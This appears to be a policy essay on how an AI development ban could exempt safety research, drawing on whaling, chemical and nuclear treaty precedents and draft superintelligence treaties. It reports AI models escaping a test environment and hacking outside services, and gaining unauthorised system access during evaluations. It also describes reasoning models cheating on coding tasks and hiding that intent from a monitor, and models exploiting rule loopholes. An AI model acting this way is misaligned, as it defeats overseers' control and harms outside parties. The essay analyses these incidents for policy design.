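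Under the EU AI Act, the developer first judges whether an exemption applies. National authorities and the European Commission, which supervises general-purpose models, can disagree, and the courts make the final decision. This gives outsiders more authority than the whaling convention did before 2014. Broad exemptions also do less harm here than they would in a ban, because the Act mostly regulates products rather than the private training of models, even dangerous ones. A ban on developing superintelligence that copied Article 2(8) would permit almost everything it was meant to stop.

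The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with those values. This condition depends on effects on people, which outsiders can assess more easily than a researcher's motives, but it would apply to few of the risks that concern MIRI until a model had already escaped control.

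Each government applies that exemption within its own jurisdiction. The conference of the parties can make recommendations about how to interpret the convention, but it has no inspectors. The article also excludes national defence from the convention and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security. The AI Act similarly excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A military laboratory would therefore seldom need to claim a research exemption.

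### What the companies stopped in 2026

AI companies have also had to decide what to leave running during their own pauses. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, along with four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had paused only some aspects of training.

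OpenAI's two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on the latest models it intended to release. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* quotes the company as saying that its largest planned run remained on hold while smaller-scale training and evaluation continued. OpenAI also stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on jobs where they could execute code, and gave priority to safety and alignment workloads. This priority was the closest either company's pause came to a safety-research exemption, and OpenAI decided which work qualified.

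OpenAI's rules for continuing work depend more on the work's risk than on its purpose. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a monitoring system that covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity, even if it is a safety evaluation, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

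Anthropic's pauses, which stopped some safety research, show why a company might want such a rule. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The company had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, and a misconfigured environment gave the models access to the internet. A safety-research exemption would almost certainly cover such evaluations because they tell developers how dangerous a model is, but in this case the evaluations also caused the harm.

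Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests of them. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, it also stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. Most of that training later resumed, but some environments stayed closed until staff reviewed them or updated the monitoring.

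The company also moved staff to safety work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers joined its security, reliability and privacy teams, and that researchers who normally worked on the early stages of training turned to safeguards. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work. These pauses lasted weeks and were meant to fix particular weaknesses, so they offer little evidence of how an exemption would hold up if a company stood to gain from stretching it for years. Anthropic has since called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" to slow the whole industry. Such a mechanism would have to specify what research could continue and who would check it.

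## How far do the treaty lessons carry over to AI safety research?

A law that banned some AI development but exempted safety research would need a way to judge requests for the exemption. The International Court of Justice's judgment on Japanese whaling suggests one. The court asked whether the killing was reasonable for the programme's stated aims, and it rejected the scale of the hunt without defining science or accusing officials of lying.

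Writers on AI treaties have mostly looked to weapons agreements. Wasil and colleagues drew lessons from five arms and export control arrangements, including the biological and chemical conventions, but did not study whaling. Scher and colleagues cite the chemical convention's challenge inspections and the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as precedents for their draft treaty. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, one of the draft's co-authors also points to the biological and chemical conventions. The example below applies the court's test to AI, which is an inference from the judgment and not an established legal view.

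### A permit request under the whaling test

Suppose a laboratory applies for a permit under a safety-research exemption to have an AI system run small training experiments. The experiments test whether a new method lowers the share of models that deceive their users. Each run trains one model, which a fixed test classifies as deceptive or not. Half the runs use the usual method, which produces a deceptive model 20 per cent of the time, and half use the new one.

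The laboratory needs many runs because chance affects training, so the same method can produce an honest model one day and a deceptive one the next. A standard formula gives the number of runs in each half, or arm, of the experiment:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of deceptive models under the usual method, and p₂ is the lower share the laboratory wants to be able to detect. The figure 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent if the two methods are equally good. The figure 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

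To detect a fall from 20 to 15 per cent, the laboratory needs 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 902 runs per arm. To detect a fall from 20 to 10 per cent, it needs 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) ÷ 0.01, or 196 runs per arm. Suppose each run uses 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of what the draft superintelligence treaty lets anyone use without oversight.

| Fall to detect | Runs per arm | Runs in both arms | Total FLOP | Time on 16 H100 chips at full speed |
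|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 15% | 902 | 1,804 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | About 3.6 years |
| 20% to 10% | 196 | 392 | 3.9 × 10²³ | About 9 months |

The laboratory would easily pass the first part of the court's test, because it has a question and a systematic way to answer it. Whether it passes the second part depends on the seven elements the court used to judge JARPA II.

| What the court examined | What the laboratory would have to explain |
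|---|---|
| Use of lethal methods | Why it must train new models instead of studying existing ones |
| Scale of the killing | Why it needs 1,804 models, and why each needs 10²¹ FLOP |
| Choice of sample size | Why it must detect a fall of 5 points and not 10 |
| Targets and actual catches | What it will do if the answer becomes clear early |
| Time frame | When it will stop and report |
| Scientific output | What it will publish or file, including failures |
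| Work with other researchers | Whether another laboratory could share its untreated models |

As in the whaling case, nobody would need to dispute the formula. Designing the experiment to detect a 5-point fall instead of a 10-point one makes it 4.6 times larger, so the laboratory has to justify that choice in its request. It might say that a method preventing a quarter of deceptive models would be worth adopting, and that a smaller experiment would probably miss the effect. That is a good reason if the laboratory writes it down before the runs begin.

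A reviewer should also ask why the laboratory records only a yes or a no for each run, when it could record how often each model deceives across several hundred test questions. If that rate averaged 20 per cent and typically varied by about 10 points from model to model, 63 runs per arm would be enough to detect a fall of 5 points, which would cut the total from 1,804 runs to 126. The two designs measure different things, and the laboratory might care more about how many models ever deceive than how often they do. Under the court's approach, the laboratory would not have to choose the best design, but it would have to show that it had considered the smaller one.

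However, the test has a serious gap when applied to AI research. In the Antarctic, the harm was the killing of more whales than the research needed, so comparing the catch with the aims was a good way to find abuse. An AI experiment of exactly the right size can still produce a method that makes models more capable. A reviewer who checked only whether 1,804 runs suited the question would miss that, so an AI exemption would also need a check on what the work produces.

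### Small runs and large totals

Every run in the example is under the draft treaty's free limit of 10²² FLOP, but the larger experiment uses in total 1.8 times the amount at which the treaty bans a single run. Whether this breaks the treaty depends on what counts as one run.

On a literal reading, the laboratory trains 1,804 separate models and needs no approval. But the draft's definition of a training run also covers "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters", which means training a model many times with different settings to find the best ones. An inspector could argue that an AI system trying one method after another is doing the same thing. The larger experiment would then be a banned run, and the draft would presume that the laboratory was trying to build superintelligence. The smaller one would need approval. If the laboratory was retraining a model that predated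 the treaty, even the smaller experiment would exceed the limit of 10²³ FLOP for such work. The draft should make clear which reading applies.

The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids most of this problem by counting each facility's total production over a year. Under a rule like the one in the AI draft, it would limit the size of each batch but not the number of batches.

The draft has something like a yearly cap on computation for small sites, though it does not present it as one. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility, and 16 such chips running continuously perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP a year. The larger experiment would take one small site more than three and a half years. A monitored data centre with 10,000 of the chips could finish it in about two days, and the rule on free runs would not require it to ask first.

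Adding up computation is less meaningful than adding up nerve agent, because a chemist can combine 1,804 one-gram samples into 1.8 kg of poison, but 1,804 weak models do not combine into one strong model. The total still matters in AI because many small runs can teach a developer how to make a large run more efficient, and because a developer might disguise one long run as many short ones. For example, a thousand successive runs of 10²¹ FLOP, each resuming from the last saved model under a new name, would produce a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft's definitions do not specify whether successive runs on the same model are added together. The simplest fix is to count all the computation that went into a model, including any that went into earlier models it was copied from.

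A separate yearly cap on exempt research would limit how much a laboratory could learn about efficiency under cover of safety. It would be easy to check at monitored sites, and a national total would stop a company from evading it by dividing its work among subsidiaries. The objection is that a cap penalises careful statistics. A laboratory with a cap of 5 × 10²³ FLOP could run the 392-model experiment but would probably miss a real 5-point improvement. The laboratory might then drop a useful method, or accept a weak result as good evidence. A cap with a procedure for larger studies seems better than a cap alone, and the chemical convention similarly allows each country one larger facility.

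### Who should judge the purpose

Japan changed its research whaling most when an outside body could reject its justification, which is the best argument for having an outside body judge AI research permits. But the International Court of Justice took nearly four years to decide the case against Japan, and Japanese ships sailed to the Antarctic every season in the meantime. An AI permit would therefore need a decision before the work began.

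*Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis of how the United States could restrict dangerous AI research, argues that a flexible agency must be fast. It also warns that a system of approvals may raise questions of procedural due process, the constitutional duty to treat people fairly before taking away something they have a right to. Speed and due process partly conflict because notices, hearings and written reasons take time. A permit office could reduce the conflict by deciding routine requests quickly and keeping full hearings for refusals.

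Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. Under the 1946 version, information on making nuclear weapons was secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless a government commission decided to release it. A safety-research exemption also needs a default for projects the agency has not ruled on. If projects are allowed until the agency objects, researchers will benefit from its delays and mistakes. If the agency must approve each project first, useful work will stop whenever it is short of staff.

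The judge's own interests matter as well. Under the longer version of the draft treaty, either the American or the Chinese inspectors can block a medium-sized training run. This protects each country from biased decisions, but it also lets a government hold up a rival's work for reasons unrelated to safety. The two versions also treat secrets differently. In *If Anyone Builds It*, the agency keeps details of declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation, while in the longer paper it passes information about them to both governments. Keeping the details confidential would give laboratories more reason to be candid, but governments would have less reason to trust the results.

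Requiring a study of safer methods would take fewer resources than most of these arrangements. The court criticised Japan for having hardly any record of considering alternatives to killing. An AI laboratory could similarly explain why it could not use prompts, study the internals of an existing model, or work with a smaller one. In the example above, a better measurement removed more than 90 per cent of the runs, which shows how much a reviewer could learn from such a study.

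Such a study can also become a formality. Japan wrote one for its next programme and set its own conditions for giving up lethal methods, including that the alternatives have a "reasonable" cost. An AI system can now produce a fluent review of alternatives in minutes, so a long document is weaker evidence of real thought than it was in 2005. Results from small models may also not hold for large ones, and a laboratory may be unable to prove that it needs the larger model until it has tried it. The agency should therefore ask for a pilot experiment on small models where possible, instead of a longer essay.

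### Money, deadlines and publication

The whaling convention let permit holders sell the meat, and critics saw the sales as a reason for the size of the hunt. To avoid a similar incentive, an AI exemption would bar laboratories from selling or releasing models trained under it. This would hardly hinder safety research, because customers have no use for most experimental models.

Extending the rule to methods would be a mistake, because methods for making models more honest are meant for the models people rely on, which companies sell. Sales are also not the main temptation, since a company could use a strong model trained under a safety permit to write code or generate training data for the next model without ever selling it. A better rule would therefore cover what happens to the model afterwards, as the wildlife trade convention did with Japan's sei whales. The laboratory would register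 each model with its permit, and would need permission to use the model for anything the permit didn't cover.

An end date addresses the separate problem that a fixed limit on computation becomes looser as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a run of 10²¹ FLOP could do what a run of 2.7 × 10²² does today, and a run of that size now needs approval. Their research restrictions aim to stop this trend, but a research exemption would make that harder. Permits that lapse after a year or two would force a review of the limits.

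Expiry dates for the whole exemption are riskier. Governments may simply renew it, as they did with the laboratory exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals. In AI, a single powerful government could instead block renewal to win a concession on something else, which would stop long studies halfway. It makes more sense for individual permits to expire while the exemption itself continues, with a regular review of which uses it covers.

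It is harder to decide whether exempt research should be published. Published results give outsiders evidence that the research was real, and the judges thought two peer-reviewed papers was little for JARPA II to have produced. Reports of failed methods are especially useful because they save other laboratories from repeating hundreds of runs. But publishing a method that also makes AI more capable gives it to everyone permanently. The draft treaty forbids states to share banned research, including by publishing it, so a researcher would need to know how the agency had classified a result before submitting a paper.

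A workable compromise would be to send every result to the agency and publish it after a capability check. American courts might object to parts of this. Scher and colleagues note that nobody has resolved whether the rule making nuclear information secret from the moment it is created is constitutional, because the government dropped the leading case in 1979 before the Supreme Court could rule.

### Models and methods can be copied

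The treaties that worked best controlled things people could count. An inspector at a chemical plant can check the stock against the plant's records. Counting does not work for trained models, because a laboratory can copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and still have the original. An inspector who watches the laboratory delete one copy cannot tell whether others remain.

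Copying also makes remedies less effective. When Japan cancelled its whaling permits on the court's orders, the killing under them stopped. Revoking an AI permit would stop further runs, but it could not recall a method that had already spread through a company. A permit system for AI therefore has to rely more on prevention, which is a reason to check results before they leave a controlled environment, though the same policy would be needlessly strict for whale research.

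Copying makes inspection easier in one respect. The website draft would let the agency rerun a declared computation at its own facility to see whether the owner described it honestly. Inspectors could not repeat an experiment on a whale that had already been killed, or on a batch of nerve agent that a laboratory had used up. The agency could rerun a random sample of the 1,804 experiments and check that they used the stated code and data. A laboratory that hid a capability experiment among them would not know which runs the agency would choose.

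### Does safety research make models more capable?

There is good evidence that some safety research also makes AI systems more useful. In 2022 OpenAI trained models on people's judgements of their answers, partly to make them more truthful and less harmful. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The training probably drew out abilities the smaller model already had instead of creating new ones, but it made the product much more useful, and the technique became a standard part of building chatbots.

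*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, published in March 2025 by OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker, supports the same conclusion. The researchers studied models that cheated on programming tasks. A second model read their written reasoning, and the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. Mild penalties made the models better behaved and more capable, since they had to solve the tasks properly. Under stronger penalties, the models kept cheating but learned to hide their intentions. The same safety technique could therefore raise capability or damage safety, depending on how strongly the developer used it.

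Anthropic's automated safety research, which Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, is less direct evidence. Their weaker model found an efficient alignment method that might also save computation in other kinds of training, but they did not measure this.

Other safety work appears to have little effect on a model's capabilities. In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported a way to prevent training from giving a model unwanted traits, such as flattery, with little or no change in its score on a broad test of knowledge. Much testing for dangerous behaviour does not change the model at all.

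These cases suggest that an exemption should be based on a project's measured effect on capability rather than on its label. A laboratory could report scores on general tasks before and after applying its method, and the agency could review large gains more closely. Current tests may miss gains that appear only in larger models, so this check would catch only some problems.

A strict ban on capability gains would favour safety research that companies would later ignore, because developers are more likely to adopt a safety method that improves the product than one that makes it worse. The agency would have to decide how much capability gain to accept in exchange for safety, which is the kind of policy judgement the whaling court was careful to avoid.

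### When the researcher is faster than the reviewer

In the Anthropic study, AI agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human proposal. Under the website draft, the agency has 30 days to answer a request to train a medium-sized model, which is enough time for more than a hundred such efforts in a row. If every new idea needed its own permit, review times would limit the pace of research.

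Automation can also make the request larger. An AI system can test 150 methods as readily as one, and at the usual 5 per cent significance level about four of 150 useless methods would look like improvements by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, which raises the requirement in the example from 902 runs per arm to about 2,260. With one shared comparison group, the programme would need roughly 340,000 runs, more than 300 times the draft's ban line. A sensible laboratory would screen the methods with fewer runs each and retest only the best few. A permit should still cover the search as a whole, because an AI system that reported only its best result could make almost any method look good.

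A provision in the draft treaty could help. For training runs large enough to need approval, the agency would agree in advance to a set of small changes that the developer could make during training. A safety permit could extend this by approving a range of methods, a limit on total computation and a list of tests, within which the AI system could choose its own experiments. Software could log each run and stop the system if it reached the permit's limits, and people would review the logs afterwards.

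Such boundaries have to withstand systems that are good at finding gaps in rules. The LessWrong essay *can we rely on law* points to research suggesting that frontier models are exceptionally good at finding legal loopholes, while legal systems are slow to close them. It concludes, fairly optimistically, that existing legal tools can keep up. If its instructions mentioned only a limit per run, an AI system might split a long run into a thousand short ones without any intention to deceive. A purpose test would help here, because it lets a reviewer reject an obvious evasion even when it stays within the numerical limits.

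If AI systems do most of the research, fewer people will know what a project is really doing. Outsiders learned what Biopreparat was for from people who had worked there, and the draft treaty tries to encourage such people to come forward. The website version offers them asylum, protects their relatives and cancels any contract that forbids them to speak. Scher and colleagues would also have inspectors interview researchers, which they think feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. With fewer such witnesses, complete records that the laboratory cannot alter would have to replace some of their testimony.

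### The cost of waiting

Slow permits can do harm. The chemical convention's 30-day notice rule, for example, delayed shipments of saxitoxin needed for shellfish tests. An AI rule could copy the later exception for tiny medical shipments by letting a laboratory give notice of a small, urgent safety experiment when the experiment starts, with the agency reviewing it afterwards.

The website draft gives some protection against delay, since silence for 30 days counts as approval. But the agency can extend its review as often as it likes, and the only remedy is an appeal to its director or council. The longer paper requires written approval and sets no deadline, so inspectors could block a project by never deciding.

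How much delay matters depends on whether the ban works. If no one is building more capable models, starting a safety experiment three months late does little harm. Delay does more harm when a secret project is under way or the treaty is about to collapse, because researchers may have little time to finish work that would make the next models safer. It also matters for models already in use. If a model that millions of people rely on turns out to be deceiving them, its developer should not have to wait a month to test a repair.

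A fast track invites abuse, because every applicant has an incentive to call its work urgent. The agency could limit it to very small runs, or to faults that someone outside the company has confirmed, and could withdraw it from laboratories that misused it.

### The case against a treaty at all

Some critics think the wording of an exemption hardly matters because governments should not sign AI safety treaties. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025), Keegan McBride and Adam Thierer argue that illiberal states would never be bound by such agreements, and that rivals would use any American restraint to catch up or move ahead. They add that states cheat when their security is at stake. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention supports this point, since the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing.

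McBride and Thierer also object to the comparison with weapons. Compliance with nuclear treaties can be monitored because nuclear arms need rare or bulky components, whereas the cost of training advanced AI is falling. To check compliance with AI rules, a government would probably need detailed access to models, data and private code, which they think companies and countries are highly unlikely to grant. They also ask "Who gets to decide what 'safe' or 'fair' means?", which is an especially awkward question for a safety-research exemption.

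Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will for their treaty, and that it would become harder to enforce if developers found ways to train dangerous models on few chips. They reply that frontier training still needs thousands of expensive chips, which intelligence agencies can look for, and that the United States and China could verify each other's conduct without having to trust each other. They also want enforcement to reach countries that refuse to join.

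The disagreement affects how narrow the exemption should be. If McBride and Thierer are right that verification would fail, a narrow exemption would restrain safety researchers in the countries that complied, while developers elsewhere continued the dangerous work. Governments that still wanted a ban would then do better to exempt safety research broadly. A narrow exemption makes sense only if inspectors can find large collections of chips and see what they are being used for.
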